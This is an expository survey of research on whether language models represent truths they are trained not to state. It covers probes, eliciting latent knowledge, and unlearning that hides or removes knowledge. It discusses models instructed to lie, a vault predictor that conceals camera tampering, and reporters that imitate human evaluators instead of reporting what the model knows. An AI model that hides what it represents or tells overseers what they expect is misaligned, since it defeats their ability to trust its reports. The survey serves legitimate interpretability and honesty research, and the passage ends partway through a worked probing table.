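# Beliefs a language model represents but is trained not to state, and whether training can remove them

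## What it means for a model to represent something it does not say

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and predicts again. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have the model predict each token in an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. All later training is called post-training, and it includes fine-tuning on example answers and training on people's ratings of the model's replies. Its uses include stopping a model from stating dangerous or private information. Such training targets the model's outputs, and it may or may not also change what the model has learned.

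Finding what a model represents but does not say requires looking at the computation between the prompt and the prediction. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes this computation. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and then transforms each list separately. The final prediction depends only on the last layer's list for the last token, so anything that affects the next word has to reach that list. A representation of a fact is a pattern in the activations that varies with the fact and that an observer can use to determine it.

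The usual instrument for reading is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations and keep separate from the model. A simple one computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at some layer, w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the labels are "true" and "false" and the probe works, w marks a truth direction: a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. The method is older than today's chatbots. According to the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether a layer's activations held such things as syntactic categories or the length of a sentence.

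Suppose a model learned in pretraining that Canberra is the capital of Australia. This is the base model, meaning the model before the training under study. Its developers then fine-tune it on a large set of questions about Australia's capital, always giving "Sydney" as the answer. Afterwards the model answers "Sydney". Does it still represent Canberra as the capital?

### Readable, used, stated

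Three claims about this model are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that a probe can read from the activations that the capital is Canberra. The second is that the model uses that information, meaning that altering it would change what the model does. The third is that the model states it.

Suppose a model's early layers still retrieve "Canberra" whenever a question mentions the Australian capital, but its later layers have learned a shortcut from the question's wording to "Sydney". A probe on the early layers would report "Canberra" with high confidence, but deleting the information it reads would not change the model's answer. Layers pass most of their information onward whether or not later layers use it, so such leftovers are to be expected. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) addresses this problem by removing a property from the activations and measuring how much performance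 on the main task suffers.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model, and told the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of simpler features, they ranked features by how heavily the probe weighted them and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were shared between the two lists. Deleting features that were on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that only the probe favoured flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. This probe's direction as a whole does influence the output, but nobody can tell from a probe's weights which parts of the activations affect the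 answer.

The layer where a probe reads information best may not be the layer where that information affects behaviour. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), which tested one model on 28 synthetic base conversations, a probe could best read a conversation partner's level of expertise at layer 8. Changing it there had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the effect began only near layer 36. Information can also affect behaviour where probes read it poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that swapping activations in the middle layers changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. A probe's failure to find information therefore does not show that the model lacks it.

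A model can also use a belief without stating it. The retrained Canberra model might answer "Sydney" when asked directly for the capital, yet plan a trip to Canberra for a user who wants to visit the national parliament. Deliberate falsehood even depends on such use because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a system trying to deceive does better with more true beliefs, just as a truthful one does. In a small example from the Gemma experiment, the model was instructed to answer falsely, and the features that affected its answers carried part of the truth signal. Deleting those features did not make the model honest, however. It changed the answers to 90 of 800 statements, and 86 of those answers went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts.

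A gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what the model states can also arise without any training to conceal. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They measured how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one, using either the model's output probabilities or a probe on its activations. The probe's ranking was better by 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of every wrong answer, but "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples. Because the probe compares answers to the same question, its success is harder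 to explain by a general sense of which questions are difficult. The result is evidence that the information can be read from the activations, but the study does not show that the model used it.

### The eliciting latent knowledge problem

In the Canberra case, the developers know the right answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem for cases where they don't. In its example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault that guards a diamond. The system is built around a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a plan whose outcome looks good to them. But a plan can look good because it tampers with the camera or replaces the diamond with a fake. To predict correctly that the footage will still show a diamond,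 the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account, so it contains information that its output doesn't show.

The natural remedy is to add a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Researchers train the reporter on simple scenes where people are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes that nobody can follow. But two different kinds of reporter do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the vault into human terms, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. Their answers are identical on scenes that people understand, so training does not favor either one. When undetectable tampering hides a theft, the translator reports the theft and the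 simulator reports that the diamond is still there. If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

Christiano and colleagues consider improving the labels by letting one person tamper with the vault and label the scene, so that the label contains something an onlooker would miss. A reporter could still match those labels by reasoning as well as possible with human concepts, but it would fail if the machine exploited physics that no human understands. ARC, the research organisation behind the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

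The report also sets a useful standard for when a model "knows" that its answer is wrong. The clearest case is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming that the event did not happen. The standard tests whether the model uses the information it doesn't state. By the same test, a model that says Australia's capital is Sydney, but places Parliament House, the embassies and the prime minister's office in the capital, Canberra, represents the correct answer and fails to report it.

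In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since given the problem a formal statement and proved a limit, without offering a solution. They separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer y about some unknown Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, by the agent's own model of the world A and given what it has observed, no other answer is more probable:

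P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every y′.

By this definition, the answer "Sydney" is untruthful, but it is dishonest only if the model still represents Canberra as the more likely capital. If the fine-tuning had changed the model's estimate, the same answer would be honest but mistaken.

Two of their theorems bear on training. If the evaluator, which need not be human, makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent that performs optimally is a simulator of the evaluator. For example, raters who sincerely believed that the capital was Sydney would select for a simulator. If the evaluator is perfect during training but would err somewhere outside it, then a training method that does not discriminate between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. This second theorem rules out a guarantee of avoiding the simulator,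 but does not establish how likely failure is. It also covers only methods that judge agents by their behaviour. It would not cover a method that inspected the activations, since such a method could prefer one of two agents with identical answers. This is one reason for the interest in probes.

### When a representation counts as a belief

To use such a method, one has to know which of the many patterns inside a model to consult. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

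The first requirement is accuracy. Decoded verdicts should mostly be true where there is good reason to expect the model to be accurate, because otherwise the representation could not help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy can only be tested on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence requires the decoded verdicts to be consistent with one another. If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is decoded as true, then "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" should be decoded as false, and paraphrasing a sentence should not change its verdict. Some early truth probes failed this requirement. When the same two philosophers tested them on sentences containing "not", accuracy fell from above 80% to between 40% and 60%.

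Uniformity means that one way of decoding works across subjects, such as chemistry and capital cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly a matter of convenience. A model might track truth with a different pattern for every topic, and it would then have beliefs of a sort, but nobody could read them systematically. The last requirement, use, is that the model must draw on the representation in deciding what to output. The test is to shift the activations from "true" towards "false" and see whether performance suffers as expected. The result is hard to judge without some idea of the model's goal, since a truthful system and a deceptive one will use the same belief for opposite purposes.

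A representation could meet all these requirements and still not be the model's own belief. To predict human writing, a model has to represent what various people think as well as what is true. It may represent what an encyclopedia would state, what most people assume and what the current user seems to believe. Each of these representations can be fairly accurate and coherent, work across subjects and affect the output. In the Canberra model, a probe that still reads "Canberra" after the fine-tuning may have found either the model's own view or its record of what reference books contain. Researchers could distinguish the two only where the books are wrong, and in those cases they usually don't know the right answers either.

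One approach is to judge belief by behavior alone, without examining the model's internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave various models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. They tested whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. For the most capable models, it ranked pairs of held-out responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time, but it did much less well for weaker models. This is good evidence that it is useful to describe models as having beliefs. It helps less with detecting concealment, because a model that had learned to treat Sydney as Australia's capital consistently, in bets and travel plans as well as quizzes, would appear to believe it. For this problem, "belief" therefore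 needs to mean a representation of something as true that the model also uses, with no implication about consciousness.

### Hidden, disabled and removed knowledge

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes concealment from erasure by whether knowledge a model has stopped stating can be recovered without changing the weights. It is concealment if a prompt, a password or some other trigger recovers the knowledge, and erasure if none does, even though light retraining may bring some of it back. Erasure in this sense includes both knowledge that remains in the model but that no trigger recovers and knowledge that is gone, so the category is worth dividing further.

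Knowledge is hidden if the model does not state it but some input brings it out. The Canberra model's knowledge is hidden if the model switches its answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra" when the user types a password or asks which city the Australian parliament sits in. Real cases come from unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge and keep the rest. In one test in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), researchers prompted a model that had been trained to unlearn facts about invented authors. When they supplied the opening words of the answer, up to the name, the model often completed it with the supposedly forgotten name. The training had mostly suppressed the form of the reply. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports recovering such knowledge by changing only the prompt, adding emphasis to the key words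 of the question.

Knowledge is disabled if no tested prompt brings it out but light retraining restores it quickly. For example, paraphrases, role-play and questions in French all yield "Sydney", but a brief round of further training brings back "Canberra". If someone later finds a prompt that works, the knowledge counts as hidden instead, so the label depends partly on how thoroughly people have searched. Some recovery methods fit neither description neatly. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes recovering unlearned knowledge by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations as the model runs. Steering changes no weights and needs no special prompt. Recovering knowledge this way is evidence against removal, but someone who can only type questions could not do it.

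Knowledge is removed if the model relearns it no faster than a comparable model that never had it. The comparison is needed because any competent model can learn the name of a capital from a handful of examples, so quick relearning alone doesn't show that the knowledge survived. To test whether a model still knows that Canberra is Australia's capital, the right comparison is a model with the same general training except for that fact. If that model needs two hundred examples to learn the fact and the retrained model needs ten, some of the knowledge survived. The standard is harder to apply to facts that can be inferred from others. A model that knows where Australia's parliament and the foreign embassies are can work out the capital without ever having stored it, so the developers must decide whether to remove those facts too.

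Other papers draw different distinctions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, classifies methods by whether the developer aims to remove knowledge or suppress it, which leaves open what a method achieves. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks outcomes from behavioural suppression to true forgetting, which would have to withstand an attacker with full access to the model's internals. Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge hidden whenever a model's activations rank answers better than its outputs do, even if no prompt can elicit that knowledge.

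A probe alone cannot show which of the three states a model is in. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, the readout for unlearned facts fell to the level of facts the model had never known, although retraining can restore some unlearned knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues from information theory that the last step, which turns activations into words, can become insensitive to a fact that earlier layers still encode. Both papers can be right, because unlearning methods differ and a failed probe shows only that this particular probe could not read the fact.

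## Why predicting text should produce a representation of truth

The text used in pretraining has no labels marking which sentences are true. It includes errors, jokes and propaganda, and a correct guess at the next token counts the same whether or not the sentence is accurate. In 2022 the AI researcher Collin Burns offered a reason to expect a model trained this way to do more than repeat whatever its text states most often. He and his colleagues had just introduced contrast-consistent search, a method for finding truth in a model's activations without labelled examples, and he wanted to explain why it should find anything.

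Burns began by observing that neural networks learn features useful for the task they train on. Image models learn to detect edges, and language models learn to represent sentiment, since a review that opens with complaints will probably continue with them. Representing truth should help in the same way. An author who has written several true sentences will probably write another, so a model that represents the text so far as true can put more probability on true continuations, and pretraining adjusts the weights towards whatever improves the predictions. Burns added that networks often represent a useful feature as a direction in activation space. If truth is such a feature, a simple probe should be able to detect it.

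In theory, the same reasoning applies to questions that no human can answer. Suppose a future model can answer such questions, and its prompt lists some of them with their correct answers. A good predictor should continue the list with more correct answers. To do so, it has to recognize that the earlier answers were correct, which it could not have learned from any human's opinion.

Burns had two serious doubts. The first was that a model might have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to sentences, much as MuZero, a program that plays board games better than people do, has concepts that nobody has connected to words. The truth of a particular sentence might then help prediction too rarely for the model to compute it. His second doubt was that a probe might find only the model's representation of what a human would say, the internal counterpart of the human simulator. He guessed that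 the models of 2022 represented only something close to this.

The argument gives a reason to expect training to make information about truth available somewhere in the network's computation. It does not establish that this information will take a form simple enough for a probe to read. To judge that, we need to look at how a network might compute it.

### How much a model gains by tracking truth

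*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) expresses mathematically the claim that truth helps prediction. Its premise, the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, is that true statements tend to appear in text alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. If a writer claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that represents the claim as false can assign a higher probability to the writer later saying that the Earth is flat.

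To measure the benefit, they built a small artificial language. Every example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "Australia Canberra Japan Tokyo". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ the whole example is true, so y = g(x) and y′ = g(x′). Otherwise both attributes are drawn at random from the full set of attributes, A. A hidden variable T is 1 for a true example and 0 for a random one.

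Consider a model that has memorised every correct attribute and must now predict y′. If it ignores what the opening pair reveals about T, the best it can do is hedge:

P(y′ = g(x′)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

P(y′ = a) = (1 − ρ)/|A| for each wrong attribute a

If it knows T, it can be certain in a true example and spread its probability evenly over all attributes in a random one. Its loss, the number of bits of surprise at the token that actually comes, is then zero in a true example and log₂|A| in a random one, or (1 − ρ) log₂|A| on average. Subtracting this from the average loss of the hedging model, and letting the number of attributes grow without limit, leaves

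H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is the entropy of T, the average number of bits needed to specify whether an example is true. With many attributes to choose from, y′ almost always reveals T, so a model that has not worked out T in advance incurs this extra loss when it predicts y′.

| Share of true examples (ρ) | Cost of ignoring T in a true example | Cost of ignoring T in a random example | Average saving from tracking T |
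|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |

Tracking truth improves prediction most when half the examples are true. The benefit shrinks as the text becomes more reliable, and disappears if the text is always true. At ρ = 0.99, most of it comes from the one example in a hundred where a model that ignored truth would be confident and badly wrong. The calculation assumes that the model can infer T perfectly from the opening pair, which is nearly right. A wrong attribute there proves that the example is random, and a random example shows the correct attribute by chance only one time in |A|. A bigger idealisation is that a quarter of all tokens in this language depend on T. In ordinary prose, truth is irrelevant to most tokens, so the average benefit per token will be much smaller.

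### How one layer can compute it

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for a way a single-layer transformer could do this. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. At each token, the layer averages over the tokens so far, multiplies the average by a learned matrix, adds the result to the current token's activations and rescales the total to a fixed length. This rescaling, called normalisation, is also standard in full-sized models.

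After training, the matrix had a regular structure. The subject "Australia" contributed a push towards predicting "Canberra", the attribute the model recalled for it, and a negative copy of itself. The attribute "Canberra" contributed the reverse: a positive copy of the subject it belongs to, "Australia", and a push against predicting "Canberra". Together the two tokens contribute

−α₁ e(x) + α₂ e(s) + β₁ u(g(x)) − β₂ u(y)

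where e marks a token as part of the input, u raises the prediction of a token, s is the subject to which y correctly belongs, and the four coefficients are positive. If the pair is true, then s = x and y = g(x), so the positive and negative terms cancel, wholly or in part. If the pair is "Australia Ottawa", the terms concern Australia, Canada, Canberra and Ottawa, and nothing cancels. The squared length of what remains is greater for a false pair by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂. With all four coefficients equal to 1, a true pair leaves nothing and a false pair leaves a vector of length 2.

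Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. When the model reaches "Japan", its activations contain a push towards "Tokyo" plus whatever remains of the earlier pair. After a true pair little remains, so rescaling enlarges the push and the model predicts "Tokyo" confidently. After a false pair much more remains, and because rescaling fixes the total length, the push towards "Tokyo" ends up smaller. The remainder also includes an equally large push towards "Canberra", so the model is appropriately less confident in "Tokyo".

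Normalisation also makes truth readable by a simple probe. Before normalisation, the remainders of false pairs point in many directions around a centre where the true pairs lie, so no flat boundary can separate the two. But every vector at a given position also contains the same component marking that position. True examples have shorter vectors, so dividing by length leaves this component larger in them, and a probe only needs to check its size. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, once the matrix has this structure, true and false examples are linearly separable at the attribute token with normalisation but not without it. When they trained every parameter, including the tokens' own vectors, probes did no better than guessing before normalisation and succeeded after it.

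The fully trained version learned in two phases. In the main experiment, with ρ = 0.99 and 512 subjects, it memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches and then predicted them with near certainty, even after a false pair. A probe began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false pair. This order fits the mechanism, because a network must be able to recall an attribute before it can compare that attribute with an observed one. Raising the share of true examples delayed the separation, which still appeared at ρ = 0.999 but never at ρ = 1.

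Small transformers with two, five or nine layers went through the same phases when trained on paired English sentences, for example about where people work. But each model learned only one kind of fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single truth direction would form across several kinds.

### Evidence from real text and a larger model

The calculation matters for real models only if falsehoods cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this on *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which they describe as a corpus of news articles. It labels each event in an article as certainly having happened, certainly not having happened ("certain-false"), or something less definite. Of the roughly 71,000 events with either of the first two labels, 2.09% were certain-false. If these were scattered at random, the chance that two events from one article were both certain-false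 would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The observed rate was 0.0009, about twice that. So if one event in an article is certain-false, another has roughly a 4% chance of being certain-false too, instead of 2%.

This is weaker support than it looks, because Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge each event from the text alone and set outside knowledge aside. "Certain-false" therefore marks an event that the text presents as not having happened. In the sentence "The army did not attack the city", the attack is certain-false, though the sentence may be true. Reports of things that did not happen cluster in these articles. False claims may well cluster too, for example on conspiracy sites, but this corpus does not measure them.

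A test on Llama-3-8B, an open model, is more informative. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete statements about which language a person speaks, each preceded by other statements of the same type. The correct completion was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. A linear probe separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. The researchers then shifted the activations at layer 11 in the direction from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. This tended to make the correct completion more probable, even after false statements.

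So this model's predictions depend on whether the preceding text is true, and changing the activations along a truth direction changes the predictions, which is evidence that the model uses that direction. This does not show that Llama relies on cancellation, and Ravfogel and colleagues think the same mechanism is unlikely to apply in full-sized models. Because the experiment used only one type of statement, the direction might also be narrower than truth and represent only whether a name and a language go together.

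### Truthful speakers

Another explanation is that a model learns to represent truth by modeling who wrote the text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, treat the training text as the output of many agents, such as the BBC or a conspiracy site. Reliable agents tend to agree on facts, and they may share other habits such as a formal style. A model can group them into a truthful persona, infer which persona wrote a prompt, and continue the text as that persona would. No single source is right about everything, so the model would rely on this grouping to extend reliability from one subject to another.

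If this is correct, a model's activations should indicate whether its answer will be truthful when it has read only the question. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early open model that follows instructions, using questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Their best probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, which is better than chance but far from reliable. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

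Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After Alpaca was trained on truthful answers to some of the questions, human judges rated 58% of its answers to the remaining questions truthful, up from 32%. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 7%. The questions were factually unrelated, so the model could not have learned the new answers from the examples, and the training must have changed something more general. That could be a habit of answering "no" rather than a representation of truth, since Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false premise, which often makes "no" the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, though false training still lowered it to 31%.

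To connect the effect with training data, they trained a small transformer from scratch on equations, each tagged with the name of the agent who wrote it. Each invented operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, op(3, 2) might correctly equal 5 (addition) and incorrectly equal 1 (subtraction). In one corpus, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In another, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, and no agent was reliable overall. Probes trained on half the operators predicted truthful answers on the other half better when the corpus contained consistently truthful agents. Without such agents, the results varied widely from run to run. In a related test, also without a consistently truthful group, the model answered falsely on behalf of the most truthful agent when given an operator that agent had not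 used in the training data. The training agent with the most similar record was wrong about that operator.

In the arithmetic experiment, probes on the last layer could read both the true result and the false one just before the model answered, whichever kind of agent it was answering for. They read the true result with 92% to 100% accuracy, compared with 45% to 48% for a control, the result of an unrelated operation. They read the false result with 79% to 96% accuracy, compared with about 25% for the control. The model seems to compute both answers and then select one. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for truthfulness might work by changing the selection. If so, a model trained to give false answers could still compute the true ones, although the researchers tested the idea only on this four-layer model.

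Ravfogel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a simple way to quantify the persona explanation. Both require that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, but they differ in how the model detects a falsehood. In the persona explanation, the model relies on features that truthful sources share, and it can form an expectation before reading any claims. In the artificial language, true and false examples look alike, and the model detects a false claim by comparing it with a fact it has memorised. A conspiracy theory written like an encyclopedia entry would mislead a model that relied on style, but not one that checked the claims. If the model had memorised nothing about the topic, it couldn't check the claims, but style might still help. A large model could use both methods, and a probe for truth might detect either.

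### Falsehoods that follow a rule

Errors in the artificial language are random, so the correct attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject, which is how Ravfogel and colleagues define truth for their purposes. But many real falsehoods are systematic, since someone with a mistaken theory makes the same mistake every time. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) examined this difference by training models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct derivation and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the wrong derivations contained random errors, while in others all the wrong derivations for a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

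The measure of preference compares the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible false solution))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Leaving out some of the false solutions would bias the comparison toward the correct one. If a problem has ten possible errors, this model gives the correct solution half of the probability and each error about a twentieth, so the correct solution is more likely than any single error even though the model is only reproducing frequencies.

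When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) gave correct solutions a share of 59.0%, which is a real but modest preference. Under the usual method, which compares one correct solution with one wrong one, the same model favoured the correct solution in 87% of pairs. Smaller models showed no preference on this corpus, but the measure is biased low for them because they assign more probability to solutions that never occurred in training.

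The models showed no preference for true solutions over ones that followed a consistent false rule, at any size. They favoured the true solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters behaved similarly, favouring the true solution in about 55% to 57% of pairs against random errors and 49% to 51% against a consistent false rule. Models also showed no preference for the original text when names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs were replaced by a fixed scheme, with every "France" becoming "Japan" and every "Paris" becoming "Tokyo". When a false rule outnumbered the truth 60 to 40, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs.

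The advantage of correct solutions appears to depend on how predictable the errors are. In one experiment, the wrong result depended on a digit visible in the problem, so the model could learn which error to expect, and the correct share fell to between 43% and 45%. The correct solution was still more probable than the specific false one the rule selected. One consistent rule was an exception. It corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the derivation correct, and it did less well against the correct solution, which reached 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

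The title refers to the idea that training favours whatever it can compress, and a consistent rule takes far fewer bits to store than a set of random errors. The experiments did not establish this. As the false rule required more stored constants, it should have been at a growing disadvantage, but the correct share did not rise. It was 55.6% with one constant and 51.3% with 64. Krestnikov has withdrawn the earlier claim and keeps compression only as a motivation.

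These measurements all concern outputs. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers may still represent which system each belongs to, and in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, both answers could be read from the model at once. The results are evidence against the stronger claim that learning to predict text is enough to make a model mark the true system as true. When two accounts are equally common and equally consistent, distinguishing them should help a model predict text, but favouring one should not.

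### What is true and what sounds true

A model could also represent how plausible a claim sounds instead of whether it is true. Most claims that sound true in ordinary text are true, so tracking plausibility would help prediction almost as much. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two a model relies on, using copies of the OLMo3 and Apertus models that their developers saved at intervals during pretraining. Each prompt began with labelled claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. The model then had to judge claims whose plausibility doesn't match their truth. For instance, a day on Mercury is longer than a year there, and frogs are not reptiles.

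During training, the saved copies switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility, even though their scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. Random jitter in training is an unlikely cause, because one more training step barely changed a saved copy's answers on the wider set of tests that includes this one. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of answering compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which prevails. They have not demonstrated this for the truth test.

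The labelled examples are consistent with judging statements either by truth or by plausibility, so they don't determine which one a model will use. A copy that judges by plausibility may no longer represent what is true, or it may represent both and use the wrong one. The test measures only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities. Its results do mean that researchers who check one saved copy of a model shouldn't assume that a copy from slightly later in the same training run will behave the same way.

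Probes are also sensitive to wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that true and false statements became harder to tell apart as superficial changes made them less like the model's training text. This happened with every probing method, dataset and model in the study, even on questions that the model answered correctly. Asking the model how likely a statement was to be true was less robust to these changes than probing. Some of the decline could come from the probes, which may have learned features of the original wording. But the results depended partly on phrasing, which should not affect a representation of truth if the meaning stays the same.

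### What the argument predicts

Given these limits, we should expect a model to learn a feature that tracks how reliable a piece of text is, judged by what the training text consistently asserts. For most well-documented facts, this matches the truth. The base model in the Canberra example was trained on many texts that name the Australian capital correctly and occasional ones that name Sydney, so it should represent "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as the kind of statement found in unreliable text. If every atlas and encyclopedia in its training text had named Sydney, the same process would have produced a feature that marked Sydney as true, and a probe that read the feature perfectly would have labeled the false statement true.

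A feature learned from predicting text will not match the truth where the text is consistently wrong, as with a misconception that experts and laypeople share. The feature should also be weak on subjects that the text rarely mentions, because a model cannot check a claim against a fact it never memorised. For questions that nobody has answered, the text contains no reliable statements to learn from. Burns's hope for those cases depends on a feature learned from settled questions also working on open ones, which none of these experiments tests.

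## How to find a truth representation and check what it tracks

To learn whether the retrained Canberra model still represents Canberra as Australia's capital, researchers need a probe and evidence that the probe tracks truth rather than something that usually goes with truth. The standard procedure is to write equal numbers of true and false statements, record the model's activations while it reads them, choose a layer and a token, and fit a probe to the activations there. Researchers then test the probe on other topics and alter the activations to see whether the model's answers change. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, followed all of these steps on Meta's open LLaMA models. Those models are old now, but the study shows clearly what each step is for.

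### Writing the statements

The model has to understand the statements, because a probe cannot find a judgement the model never made. Marks and Tegmark used short sentences from fixed templates. Some placed a city in a country, some translated a Spanish word, and some compared two numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also made an opposite version of each set by adding "not" to the sentences about cities and Spanish words and replacing "larger" with "smaller" in the comparisons.

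Negated sentences help separate truth from probability, because true sentences are usually also probable. In the plain sentences about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. In the negated sentences, the correlation was −0.63. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. A probe that detects probability instead of truth would therefore do well on the plain sentences and badly on the negated ones. The researchers also collected 10,000 pieces of non-factual text that ended in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A probe trained on these texts detects only probability, so it serves as a baseline for the truth probes.

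### Choosing a layer and a token

Most of a model's activations have no bearing on whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark searched for the relevant ones by patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. They gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:" and saved all the activations. Then they changed "Toronto" to "Chicago", which makes the statement false, and ran the model again, replacing one list of activations at a time with the saved version. If a replacement moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that list carried information the answer depended on.

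Replacing activations mattered in three places. The activations over the city's name probably encode which city it is. Those over the prompt's last token encode the answer the model is about to give. The third group was between these, over the end of the statement and its full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement but has not begun to answer. The researchers guessed that the model stores its judgement of the statement there, and for LLaMA-2-13B they took the activations over the full stop at layer 15. When they used the statement's last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, so sentences ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false.

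### Fitting the probe

The simplest probe needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

p(h) = σ(θ · h)

Here h is an activation with the overall average already subtracted, so the probe needs no constant b. Marks and Tegmark call this method mass-mean probing. The common alternative, logistic regression, chooses the weights that best separate the labelled examples.

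Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and there are four true and four false statements. In the table below, the average true activation is (2, 0) and the average false one is (−2, 0), so θ = (4, 0). The probe's score before applying σ is therefore four times the activation's first number, and a positive score means the probe classifies the statement as true.

| Statement | Activation | Score from θ | Score after correction |
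|---|---|---|---|
| True | (5, 3) | 20 | 5.8 |
| True | (−1, −3) | −4 | 3.1 |
| True | (3, −1) | 12 | 8.4 |
| True | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.4 |
| False | (1, 3) | 4 | −3.1 |
| False | (−5, −3) | −20 | −5.8 |
| False | (−1, −1) | −4 | −0.4 |
| False | (−3, 1) | −12 | −8.4 |

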